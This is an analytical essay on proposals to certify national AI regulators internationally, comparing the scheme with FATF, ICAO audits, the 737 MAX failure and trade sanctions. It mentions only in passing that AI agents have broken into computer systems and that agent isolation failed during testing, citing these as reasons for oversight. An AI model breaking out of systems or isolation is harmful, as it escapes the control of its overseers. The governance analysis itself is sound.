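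Each country gets two sets of ratings. Technical compliance is whether the required laws, powers and institutions exist. The assessors judge it against 40 Recommendations, on a scale from compliant to non-compliant. Effectiveness is whether the system achieves its purpose in practice, and here they rate 11 "immediate outcomes" as high, substantial, moderate or low. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, the outcomes were as follows:

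1. The country understands its risks and coordinates its policies.
2. It cooperates with other countries.
3. Supervisors oversee banks and other businesses according to risk.
4. Those businesses take precautions and report suspicious transactions.
5. Criminals cannot hide behind companies and trusts.
6. Investigators use financial intelligence.
7. The authorities prosecute and punish money laundering.
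8. They confiscate the proceeds of crime.
9. They prosecute and punish the financing of terrorism.
10. They stop terrorists from raising and moving money.
11. They block funds for weapons of mass destruction.

A country whose prosecutors have never used its money laundering law can still comply fully with the Financial Action Task Force's Recommendation on criminalising money laundering. But it can get a low rating on the seventh outcome, which covers investigation and prosecution. Assessors ask for the numbers of investigations and convictions, the value of confiscated assets and accounts of real cases, and they weigh these against the risks the country faces. They expect different results from a small island with many shell companies than from a large economy with a drug trade.

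In its own review of the results, published in April 2022, the FATF found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations under the Recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Countries did much worse in practice. Although 52 per cent had the laws needed to identify the real owners of companies, only 9 per cent were achieving the intended outcome.

Part of that gap comes from how the FATF assesses countries. A country that passes a new law can have its technical rating raised within a year or two, whereas the FATF normally reassesses effectiveness only at the next full evaluation, many years later. Assessors also have no direct measure of the problem, because nobody knows how much money criminals launder. But a lag in the ratings can hardly explain a difference between 52 and 9 per cent. The rise from 36 to 76 per cent is good evidence that governments change their laws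 when peers grade them and publish the grades. The public lists of deficient countries, which can make foreign banks wary, surely helped too, as did the countries' own scandals, so the figures do not measure how much of the change the evaluations caused.

In 2016, FATF assessors gave the United States the lowest rating for preventing the misuse of companies. In January 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, and in 2024 the FATF raised the corresponding technical rating. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from this requirement. The statute remains in place, so a reviewer who checked only whether the law existed would have missed the most important change.

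Aviation's auditors are moving towards the FATF's approach. ICAO reports that it recently trained more than 110 of them to distinguish a process that exists formally from one that people apply in practice.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then probably the most respected aviation regulator in the world, had approved the design.

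The FAA had not directly checked most of the Boeing 737 MAX. US law lets the agency delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 of these employees at Boeing. During development, Boeing made the plane's flight-control software considerably more powerful, and the FAA specialists who needed to know did not get a full account of the change. Nine foreign authorities joined a review of the certification, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Nine CAAs to Join FAA in 737 MAX Review*. The reviewers concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently.

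The audit results that ICAO had would not have stopped the approval of Boeing's 737 MAX. ICAO audited the United States in 2007 and gave it about 91 per cent, one of the highest scores in the world. This was two years before the FAA set up the version of its delegation arrangement with Boeing that it used for the MAX, and four years before Boeing launched the aircraft. The score was probably deserved, but it was out of date by the time the MAX was approved.

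A well-timed audit could have done better, because the relevant questions were within ICAO's remit. Its critical elements require a state to have enough qualified staff, provide guidance on conflicts of interest, and supervise the people it designates to do safety oversight on its behalf. ICAO also holds that a state stays responsible for whatever it delegates and needs enough people to deal with those who do the work. An auditor could have compared the number of FAA engineers with the number of Boeing delegates, asked how often the FAA had overruled the delegates, and interviewed them privately about pressure from their managers. These checks would have shown that the FAA was dangerously dependent on Boeing.

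It would not have revealed the software's reliance on one sensor unless the auditors had opened the right file. If an airliner's certification consisted of 90 packages of work and the auditors read five at random, they would have a less than 6 per cent chance of picking the one with the fatal flaw, and they would still need an engineer able to recognise it. Their odds would improve if they chose by risk, starting with late changes to flight controls that the regulator had left to the manufacturer. But they would still be repeating a small part of the regulator's work, and an international body would have the resources to do that only occasionally.

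The FAA's reputation made the consequences worse, because most countries accepted its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX with few checks of their own. Aviation certification relies on regulators trusting one another. If countries stop doing their own checks once a national regulator is certified, one mistake by that regulator affects all of them. After the second crash, China and European countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and the European regulator then examined the redesigned version itself. A certificate for AI regulators would be safer if other countries kept some capacity to test models themselves.

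*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of AI companies, cites aviation's history as a warning against relying too heavily on a manufacturer's self-certification. It also notes that governments struggle to match private salaries and keep specialists, and concludes that private auditors should do more of the work under public oversight. Such auditors would be more independent than Boeing's own employees were, but they too would need a regulator with enough expertise to challenge their work, and the FAA lacked that expertise.

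### How far the comparison with AI holds

The three schemes show that nearly all governments will accept an audit of their regulators. ICAO has audited 187 of its 193 members, and the IMO's coverage is almost as complete. Auditors could examine an AI authority's staff numbers, legal powers and speed of enforcement as easily as an aviation authority's, and could adapt ICAO's list for this purpose without much difficulty.

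The technical questions are harder to adapt to AI. ICAO's auditors know what a competent inspection of an airline looks like, because investigators have spent decades working out why aircraft crash. There is no comparable agreement on which tests show that a frontier model is safe to release, so an AI regulator could satisfy every audit question and still approve a dangerous model. A regulator's effectiveness would also be hard to measure, because a country may have two or three frontier developers that release a few major models each, whereas aviation accident rates are based on tens of millions of flights a year. Reports of incidents and near misses would give assessors more data, but accident investigation is the area where states score lowest of the eight that ICAO audits, at 56 per cent, even though they have been investigating aircraft accidents for much longer than AI incidents.

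The pace of change is easier to deal with. ICAO published a new edition of its audit questions at the end of 2024, but its auditors began using the new questions on companies' safety management only in August 2026. Ho and colleagues expected AI standards to struggle to keep up with progress, and on that timetable they would. However, an AI body could audit the few countries with frontier developers every year, which would take fewer visits than ICAO makes now, and audit the others less often.

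ICAO's audits are still useful if a few small states stay away, whereas an AI scheme would need the United States and China. Both countries lend auditors to ICAO because both lose when aircraft crash, and neither reveals much by letting foreign auditors check how many inspectors it has. Cooperation against money laundering has proved more divisive, and the FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the war in Ukraine. In AI, a strict regulator may slow its own country's developers, and its files may describe capabilities that rivals would like to copy. The United States and China might well agree to audits of their laws and staffing, but they are much less likely to open the case files, where auditors would have to look for the next failure like the 737 MAX.

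## The proposal to certify national AI regulators

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would audit AI regulators much as ICAO audits aviation authorities. They call this approach jurisdictional certification. Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, published a simpler version of the plan in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. Both versions depend on outsiders being able to judge a regulator without inspecting the companies it regulates. That assumption is reasonable for a country's laws but much more doubtful for its enforcement of them.

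### The 2023 design

Trager and colleagues limited the IAIO to civilian AI because private companies do most frontier development and because they expected military arms control to move more slowly. They hoped that arms control could later borrow methods from the civilian scheme. Their formal definition of civilian AI depends on who builds a system, but elsewhere they draw the line by how people use it, so the boundary is unclear in some cases. A commercial model that an army licenses and adapts would be civilian by the first test and military by the second.

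*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major countries would be enough to found the IAIO. The founders would work through it and with their national regulators to agree on minimum standards and a procedure for certifying countries. Since members would enforce the IAIO's verdicts themselves, they would not need a treaty giving it powers over them.

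The IAIO would then assess whether each country has put the standards into law and whether it can reliably enforce them. A country could fail on either. Trager and colleagues expected the auditors to judge enforcement by its results, as the FATF does when it rates effectiveness. Countries could choose their own legal methods as long as they met the standard.

As one possible standard, the 2023 paper describes three licences that a certified country would have to require.

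- **A licence for each large model.** Before training starts, the developer tells the regulator what data, methods and hardware it will use. The developer or an outside evaluator assesses the risks, and the regulator must be able to confirm that the training really took place on the stated hardware. After release, the regulator controls access to the model and sets security rules against copying its weights.
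- **A licence for each company that trains such models.** The company has to show that its systems are secure, follow guidance on sharing models and document its record of keeping the rules.
- **A licence for each large data centre and its operator.** The operator must account for all the AI chips it buys, refuse to serve unlicensed developers or projects, and report customers who train frontier models.

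The data centre licence is a check on the other two. A developer that wanted to hide a training run from the regulator would also need a data centre operator willing to risk its own licence. The check fails if the developer owns the data centre, as several of the largest developers do.

In 2023, Trager and colleagues gave example thresholds of 10^24 FLOP for models and 1,000 chips for data centres. The two figures are consistent, since 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed would take about four weeks to do 10^24 operations. Both are now outdated. Training Llama 3.1 in 2024 took 38 times as much compute as the model threshold, and a site with 100,000 H100s would pass that threshold in about seven hours. Trager and colleagues expected the model threshold to change as training methods improved. They also suggested measuring data centres by total computing speed, so that the rule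 would not have to be rewritten for every new chip.

Updating the thresholds could expose secrets. To set a sensible compute threshold, the IAIO would need to know how efficient the best training methods have become, and developers guard those methods closely. Trager and colleagues point out that a regulator can estimate efficiency from the compute a model used and its test scores, without seeing the method. Otherwise, the IAIO could adopt a threshold that a leading state recommends without fully explaining it. Other members might accept that once or twice, but probably not if the new threshold burdened their companies more than the recommending state's.

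### Monitoring companies for states that ask

Many countries could not afford a regulator able to examine a frontier developer. The IAIO would therefore offer to monitor companies on behalf of any government that asked. IAIO staff would do the technical work, and the government would impose penalties under its own law. The country would avoid the cost of setting up an agency, updating its methods whenever the standards changed and protecting its files from hackers. It might also be certified sooner.

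The countries with the most frontier development are the least likely to use this service. The more probable users are countries with large data centres or with companies that adapt models built elsewhere. The service would also be useless if a country's government were not prepared to act, so Trager and colleagues would require a credible link between the IAIO's findings and national penalties before treating the country as fully compliant.

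The IAIO would also have a conflict of interest when certifying countries that use its monitoring service, because it would be assessing its own work. Trager and colleagues think these countries might cost less to certify, presumably because the IAIO would already know the companies. They assign monitoring and certification to separate parts of the organisation, which helps, but both parts would answer to the same governing body. It would be safer for auditors from other countries' regulators to assess the countries that the IAIO monitors.

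The other optional part of the design is a registry that records each AI chip's owner, location and unique identifier. It would give the IAIO evidence that does not come from the national regulator. If the registry listed 40,000 chips in a country whose regulator had licensed data centres holding 25,000, the auditors could ask where the other 15,000 were.

### Trager's revision of December 2026

Trager (2026) proposes a new, much simpler version, called an "AI stability organization". Leaders or ministers would found it with a declaration, as the G7 founded the FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit statement. Its members would agree on safety standards and write them into national rules. The organisation would certify the countries that meet the standards and list those that do not, and members would trade AI technology only with countries that qualify. No international inspectors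 would enter companies. Trager thinks governments could set it up within months.

Under his newer examples of standards, which no longer centre on licences, countries might have to ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and make developers accept monitoring and safety evaluations by third parties. They might also have to ensure that recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops the next generation of AI with little human involvement, happens only under strict supervision and that someone can stop it.

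Firms that supply compute to frontier developers would also give the organisation data, and leading developers would share information with it under agreements. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, summarising the article, compares this with the duties of banks, as compute providers would analyse activity on their systems and report breaches. Because all members would impose the same duty, a provider would have less reason to fear losing customers to less strict competitors. A global compute registry could follow.

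Founding the body by declaration is not a major change from the 2023 paper, which noted that several effective international bodies had no founding treaty. Trager gives new reasons for hurrying. He cites the cases in which AI agents broke into computer systems, and he sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of development.

The licences probably disappeared because most leading countries have not adopted licensing. In 2023 Trager and colleagues expected these countries to adopt licensing, or something close to it, soon, together with liability rules. The EU and California instead rely on notification and reporting duties. A standard that required all three licences would now exclude the United States, the EU and probably China, leaving the organisation with almost nothing to certify.

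The data from companies is the most valuable addition, because the 2023 design relied heavily on what governments chose to report. But a developer that runs its own data centres would be reporting on itself. According to Actualno, Trager accepts that his organisation could not stop secret state programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections.

In Fortune (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, made a similar case for a body modelled on the FATF. She argues that nuclear weapons are the wrong comparison because states built them at identifiable facilities, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world. This is a good argument for auditing governments but a less convincing one about detection, because a bank transfer has a sender, a recipient and an amount, while a cloud provider may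 know only that a customer used many chips for many weeks.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the opposite view of inspections. The international agency it proposes would help to harmonise national rules, and in time states could let its auditors into data centres to run tests. These inspections would address doubts about enforcement more directly than any audit of a regulator. They would also depend on the United States and China granting the kind of access that Trager's design lets them refuse.

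### Whether public laws make certification easy

Trager argues that adoption of the standards would be easy to verify because the rules would be public. He writes that people could find out whether the US government makes companies report AI incidents by reading American laws and executive orders, without sending inspectors to California.

Even this example requires some judgement, because the general duty to report incidents exists only in state laws. Executive orders are also easy to reverse. In January 2025, the Trump administration revoked President Biden's order on AI and asked federal agencies to rescind what they had done under it (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). Any finding that relied on the order would have become outdated at once.

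A checklist can also mislead when the law stays in force. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which creates an official status for organisations that independently verify AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law does not oblige any developer to use one. An auditor who checked only whether California had a legal framework for independent verification would still have to record that it did.

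These are ordinary legal problems, and Trager is right that a competent team could solve most of them from a desk. Assessing enforcement is different because an auditor who wants to know whether a regulator would stop a dangerous release has to see what its staff did when a test went badly. The relevant files may contain trade secrets and instructions for misusing the model.

There is already some evidence that practice lags behind the law. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), co-led by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of Trager's 2023 co-authors, assessed how prepared 24 countries were in August 2026. More than half had relatively stable laws, policies and ethical rules. Only seven had reached that level on an indicator covering resources, willingness to govern and capacity to implement rules, and only six had on incident reporting. The assessors used public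 information, so they may have underrated regulators that do good work without publishing it, which is a reason to visit regulators before certifying them.

Auditors could learn much without entering a company. They could read a sample of the regulator's files under confidentiality rules and compare its list of training runs with reports from compute providers. They could also count refusals, fines and orders to fix problems, but these counts would be hard to interpret. A regulator that has never refused a release may be lax, or it may have persuaded companies to fix problems before asking for approval. An auditor reviewing the EU's AI Office in early December 2026 would have only four months of enforcement to examine.

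The auditors could test the regulator with a staged exercise, giving it an invented set of alarming test results to see who reads them, how quickly they react and whether they have the legal power to halt the release. The exercise would not expose any company's secrets, and it would work even in a country that had never had a real case. Staff who know they are being watched will behave better than usual, but the exercise would still reveal missing powers or expertise.

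### One country, from application to withdrawal

Arvenia is an invented country with one frontier developer, six large data centres and an AI regulator with 40 staff. To certify Arvenia, the IAIO would ask its two questions and use the working methods of aviation and finance auditors.

Arvenia's government applies for certification by sending the IAIO its AI law, the regulator's budget and staff list, and a register of the models, companies and data centres the regulator has licensed. The IAIO's lawyers compare the law with the standard clause by clause. They find that the law exempts models a developer keeps for internal use, so the regulator would have no authority over an accident during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Arvenia's parliament takes eight months to remove the exemption.

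Six auditors then spend two weeks with the regulator, which has licensed 11 large training runs in two years. They read the files on the four most capable models. In two of them, the regulator's risk assessment repeats the developer's almost word for word. The auditors also notice from the data centres' reports that one customer ran two jobs at the same time at different sites. Each job used 60 per cent of the compute that requires a licence, but the two were parts of a single training run, which was 20 per cent over the threshold. The regulator had received reports of both jobs but had not added their compute together.

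The auditors send Arvenia a draft, and it has a month to dispute their findings before the IAIO's members decide. Arvenia's law meets the standard, but its enforcement does so only in part. If the members could only grant or refuse a full certificate, they would have to refuse it or overlook the weak enforcement. They instead certify Arvenia for one year, on condition that the regulator hires its own evaluators and adds up each customer's computing across sites. They publish the decision and the conditions.

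At renewal, the auditors check both conditions and re-examine some things that passed the first time. They learn that the regulator delayed a release for five weeks until the developer fixed a weakness in how it isolated its agents. The file on that case is better evidence of enforcement than the larger staff list, and Arvenia gets a two-year certificate.

Ten months later a new government halves the regulator's budget and lets the developer approve its own tests. The law allows the regulator to delegate testing, so anyone reading only the statute would not notice the change. Former employees alert another member state, which asks for an early review. The IAIO puts Arvenia on a public list of countries with deficiencies and gives it six months to fix them. The government does nothing, and Arvenia loses its certificate.

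Losing the certificate affects every AI company in Arvenia, including the careful ones. It is also unclear what should happen to models they trained while the country was certified. Under the 2023 paper's proposal, importing countries would require that any AI used in developing a product was trained in a certified jurisdiction, which could mean certified at the time of training or certified now. If older models remain acceptable, losing the certificate harms Arvenia's companies only gradually. If not, it also harms foreign companies that built products on those models in good faith. The IAIO would have to settle this before the first withdrawal, while nobody yet knows whose companies will be harmed.

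### Certificates for companies and products

Other AI certification schemes already exist, but they assess different things. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that an outside auditor can certify a company against this standard, whereas the related ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, is only guidance. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has suitable policies, procedures and accountable people, but not that a particular model is safe or that a public authority would step in if it were unsafe.

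Independent verification organisations would examine AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding by these organisations to apply to a specific version and use of a system, so a new version would need a new review, and a finding made in one country would not automatically apply in another. A jurisdictional certificate, by contrast, covers everything a country's regulator is responsible for, including models that nobody has built yet. That breadth makes it convenient for trade, but it gives a buyer little information about any one product.

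Accreditation means deciding who is fit to verify AI systems. California's Government Operations Agency will do this under SB 813, and Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five verifiers. The IAIO's work would be similar, since it would also assess bodies that assess others. But an accreditor usually deals with private evaluators and can withdraw their right to work, whereas the IAIO would judge a public authority that it could not close down.

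Under mutual recognition, regulators accept one another's approvals. Trager and colleagues note, for example, that Chinese aviation law recognises foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them at least match ICAO's minimum standards. AI regulators could likewise accept approvals from any regulator with an IAIO certificate, without negotiating a separate agreement with each country. The United States would probably still want to assess foreign AI regulators itself, as it does with foreign aviation authorities alongside ICAO.

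*Position* (2026) proposes attaching the credential to the AI system. Each system would carry a machine-readable label that authorities in any country could read, with comparable figures for bias, energy use and the origin of its data. The label could reduce paperwork, but somebody would still have to verify the figures, and none of them measures how dangerous a frontier model is.

| Scheme | What the assessors examine | What a pass means |
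|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | A country's laws and regulator | The country can apply the agreed standard to its companies |
| Management-system certification | A company's policies and procedures | The company manages AI in an orderly way |
| Independent verification | A version of an AI system in a stated use | That version met the criteria for that use |
| Accreditation | An organisation that tests or audits | The organisation is competent and independent |
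| Mutual recognition | Another country's approval process | Its approvals are valid here too |

A ranking of countries also differs from certification, because no country applies for it and there is no pass mark. The World Internet Conference report comes close to a ranking. It gives each of 24 countries a tier from S, the highest, to D on 22 indicators, but lists the countries alphabetically within income groups and warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking. Anyone could still turn the tiers into a league table, but a country's position in it would not show whether the country met a sensible minimum, since all 24 might meet it or none might. Such a comparison is more useful for choosing which regulators to visit first.

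### Whether there is a standard to certify against

Governments have not yet agreed on an international safety standard for frontier AI, though Faveri and colleagues cite a collection of more than 1,400 standards related to AI. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues that governments and international organisations keep producing principles while neglecting the institutions needed to carry them out. It also says that governments, companies and researchers each use their own methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

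The disagreement is most serious for the greatest dangers. For example, Trager's suggested ban on models that pose serious biological risks would require governments to agree on how to measure the risk, how much more help a model may give than a textbook or search engine, and whether safeguards count if a user can remove them. Otherwise, a country could adopt the ban and define "serious" so that none of its own models qualified. Kalkar and colleagues note that even within the United States, state and federal authorities have not fully settled or harmonised the criteria for verifying AI systems.

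There has been more progress on how to run tests. In February 2026 the international network of government testing institutes published points of consensus on automated evaluations. Agreeing on which results should block a release is much harder, because only that decision can cost a company money.

The first certificates would therefore have to be based mainly on a country's procedures. California and New York both already require safety frameworks and incident reports. An international minimum could adopt California's 15-day deadline for reports and let jurisdictions with shorter deadlines keep them. It could also require each country to have a regulator that can demand documents and halt a release, and to have its most capable models evaluated by outsiders. Auditors could check all of this now, although a country could meet these requirements and still have a dangerous developer.

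Compulsory licences would be harder to agree on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects that countries may at some point require approval before large training runs. According to Biometric Update, Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia, argued against a licensing regime in November 2026. He called instead for confidential notification, risk assessment and restricted access to models with serious cyber capabilities.

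Trager expects the organisation to update its standards quickly after incidents, as the FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the FATF had already existed for 12 years, and its members had regulators, common methods and experience of tracing money. An AI body would have to develop most of that first. Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 in December 2026, hopes the G20's leaders will agree on common AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Greek news site Enikos, citing an analysis in Politico. Few people know what the agreement would contain, and the American government resists international regulation. Governments could found the organisation within months, as Trager says, but if they waited for the G20's standards, it could hardly certify any regulators before 2028.

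## Trade restrictions on countries that fail certification

A government would want an AI certificate mainly because its companies could lose trade without one. Trager and colleagues propose trade restrictions that they call conditional market access. Members would refuse to import AI products if any part of the supply chain ran through an uncertified country. They would also refuse to sell such a country what it needs to build AI, which Trager's 2026 revision lists as advanced chips, the machines and materials for making them, cloud services and the most capable models.

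If Arvenia, the invented country in the example above, lost its certificate, a French bank could no longer buy software from Arvenia's developer. A Canadian company that had built a product on the developer's model could not sell it to the bank either. Arvenia's data centres could not order new chips from Taiwan, and its researchers could not rent computing power from a provider in any member country.

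Governments already coordinate export bans of this kind. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, tell their members which exports are sensitive, and a "no undercut" policy stops one member from taking an order that another has refused. Both groups deal with some fairly ordinary equipment, which is encouraging for AI. But Trager and colleagues expect certification to be only a minimum condition for exports. The United States could still refuse to sell chips to China even if it were certified, so China would have less reason to seek certification.

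### Why exclusion might work

The argument for conditional market access has four premises:

1. Uncertified countries want to sell AI to members or buy AI inputs from them.
2. Members can tell which products come from uncertified countries and which customers are in them.
3. Members will impose the restrictions even though their own companies lose business.
4. Exclusion costs a government more than meeting the standard would.

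If all four are true, governments will seek certificates out of self-interest.

Sanctions often fail because members do not impose them. Each government wants the offender to suffer but would prefer that other countries give up the trade. Trager and colleagues suggest making the restrictions part of the standard itself. A member whose laws allowed trade with uncertified countries would then fail its own assessment, and the other members would have to stop trading with it too. Enforcement would become the default, and governments would have to act together to change the rules rather than to enforce them. Trager and colleagues say a similar requirement has worked well in parts of maritime regulation.

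The reversal is only partial, because members still decide who gets a certificate. If they do not want to lose a large trading partner, they can judge that its regulator just meets the standard. The FATF has put Turkey and South Africa on its grey list of countries under increased monitoring, although both are members. It has never listed the United States, even after giving it the lowest rating for preventing the misuse of companies.

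Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that the stricter agreement would be harder to launch, and that if one key market left, the others might follow. Suppose the members' combined market is worth 100 and a country worth 40 leaves. Another member, worth 15, thinks enforcement is worthwhile only if the total is at least 65, so it leaves too. The total is now 45, too little for a third member that needs 50. The strict rule makes this worse because every remaining member would have to stop trading in AI with the country that left. If that country were the United States, most members would probably rather drop the rule, leaving each government to decide for itself whether to impose restrictions.

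### What exclusion has achieved in other fields

The closest precedent is a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) programme that rates foreign aviation regulators against ICAO's standards. Countries in Category 1 meet the standards. Airlines from Category 2 countries can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and those that do not yet fly there cannot start, according to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*. Airlines can get around these limits by hiring aircraft and crew from a properly supervised airline. Since 2022, the FAA has frozen a country's services as soon as it gives notice that it will reassess the country.

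The FAA's first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the regulators it examined. By 2022, 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1, which the agency presents in the Federal Register (2022) as broad evidence that the programme works. However, since 2013 the FAA has dropped countries from the list if their airlines neither fly to the United States nor sell seats jointly with American airlines, and their regulators have little contact with the agency. Some of the weakest regulators may therefore have left the list without improving, which would make the programme look more effective than it is.

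The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021 and restored it 28 months later, after sending experts several times to help the Mexican regulator. Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries fell from 32 per cent to about 27 per cent, according to Argus Media's *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023). A critic quoted by Courthouse News said it fell from 35 per cent to between 16 and 18 per cent, and accused the United States of economic motives. Aviacionline reported that the airlines' association claimed losses of a billion dollars. Even if the smallest of these estimates is right, the loss was enough to keep the Mexican government working on the problem for more than two years.

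Mexico had little choice, because US routes make up 65 per cent of its scheduled international airline capacity, according to ch-aviation. The United States also had a clear legal basis, since its standard air transport agreement already lets either side restrict an airline that breaks the rules, normally after consultation, as the FAA explains. AI companies do not need a foreign government's permission for each new service, so members would have to create most of the equivalent powers.

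Shipping has a milder penalty that inspectors can apply to individual ships. European and Canadian port authorities, who work together under the Paris Memorandum, have in recent years detained roughly 3 to 4 per cent of the ships they inspected. They ban ships registered in the worst-performing states after a third detention in three years. A careful shipowner can therefore keep trading with ships registered in one of those states, though they will be inspected more often. Careful companies in Arvenia would not have that option.

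In finance, the pressure on listed countries comes mainly from private banks. The FATF's grey list does not formally restrict any transaction, while its blacklist requires members to make their banks examine business with listed countries more closely. Banks fear large fines and losing the relationships they need to clear dollar payments, so they often leave blacklisted countries altogether, and they become more cautious about grey-listed ones.

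Economists disagree about how much grey-listing costs a country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that it cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, based on data from 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Several earlier studies found little or no effect, but one that used records of cross-border payments found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer of them.

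A newer study finds a smaller effect but isolates it better. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, compared capital flows just before and just after the FATF published each decision, and found that inflows dropped by about 1.4 per cent of quarterly GDP. The drop almost disappeared when they randomly reassigned the listings to other FATF announcement dates 500 times. The total loss over a year was about 0.65 per cent of GDP, or $650 million for an economy of $100 billion. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss reversed when a country left the list. These estimates exclude banks that withdrew during the evaluation, so the full cost is probably higher.

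The most important result for AI is that listing hurt emerging and developing economies more. Their bank inflows fell by about 1.5 per cent of quarterly GDP, compared with 0.6 per cent in other countries. Kida and Paetzold excluded China because of its size. The evidence that listing hurts therefore comes mainly from countries that depend on foreign banks, and it is of little use for predicting how a superpower would respond. Lagarda and Verastegui also stress that they measured financial pressure, not whether money laundering fell.

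### Whether treaties with penalties work better

Trager and colleagues support their proposal with *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), a review that collected 224 quantitative studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect overall.

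Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* compares four features of treaties in the fields where treaties generally failed: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. This supports penalising countries that fail certification instead of only publishing the results. The review also found larger effects for treaties negotiated by smaller groups, which favours starting the IAIO with a few countries.

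Trager and colleagues read slightly too much into the review when they cite it as evidence for enforcing safety rules through trade. A treaty that lowers tariffs gives each government something its exporters want, whereas a safety treaty with trade penalties requires governments to give up trade. The reviewers also did not find that shipping treaties work, even though port inspectors can detain ships. Governments may also accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case it would be a mistake to attribute their compliance to the penalties.

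### Which AI products a border can stop

Chips and chip-making machines are the easiest goods to control, because they have to be shipped and few companies make them. Trager points to the Netherlands for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, to Germany for their optics, to South Korea for memory, and to Japan and Taiwan for materials. The Dutch company ASML makes all the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. But a ban on new machines would take years to have a serious effect, because factories can keep using the ones they have. A ban on finished chips or memory would slow new data centres within months, although existing ones would keep running.

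Companies can get around a ban on hardware by using it remotely. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby argues, in a column summarised in Financial Radars' *Op-Ed* (2026), that Chinese companies have avoided American chip controls by renting capacity in foreign data centres. This is presumably why Trager included cloud services. A cloud provider can refuse customers from an uncertified country, but it also has to recognise shell companies that they register elsewhere. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in June 2026, which suggests that many companies are not ready to screen customers this way.

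Imports are harder to stop than exports. A government can fine companies that pay for a banned foreign AI service, but it can do much less about a model whose weights anyone can download, because the file crosses the border once and then runs on local computers. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export rules to need further development. An import ban would still work against large companies, which have auditors and lawyers and whose payments matter most to a foreign developer. It would do little to stop individuals or criminals from using the model.

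Tracing a product's AI origin is the least realistic part of the plan. Trager and colleagues compare it with certified wood, where every company that handles the timber must be certified because nobody can tell good timber from bad by looking at it. They add that techniques exist for marking digital files and recording their history, but these records depend on honest suppliers. If a carmaker's engineers use an uncertified model to write part of the braking software, the finished code may contain no sign of it. A workable rule would probably cover AI models, services that provide access to them and products with a model inside, but not other products made with AI's help.

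### Whether world trade law allows the bans

Trager and colleagues conclude in an appendix that the restrictions would probably be legal. They assume that the World Trade Organization's (WTO) rules apply to AI, which is still debatable. The rules forbid arbitrary discrimination between countries but let governments restrict trade to protect life and health or their essential security. The agreement on technical standards also favours measures based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

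A ban on safety grounds might have to pass a necessity test. WTO judges would consider how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think a well-designed ban would pass if it reduced the risks. That condition is demanding, since banning a model that anyone can download might reduce them very little.

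The most relevant WTO case, which the appendix does not discuss, concerned a United States ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way the United States had applied it, partly because it excluded shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats had used the approved turtle-safe nets. The United States then agreed to accept foreign programmes that were comparably effective, and to admit individual shipments of shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods. The Appellate Body approved the revised scheme in 2001.

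Country certificates can be legal, but a ban on AI trade with uncertified countries would be less open to legal challenge if careful companies there could qualify on their own. This exception would weaken the pressure on those countries' governments, because those companies would no longer suffer from their governments' failures. Someone would also have to inspect the companies, which Trager's design is meant to avoid.

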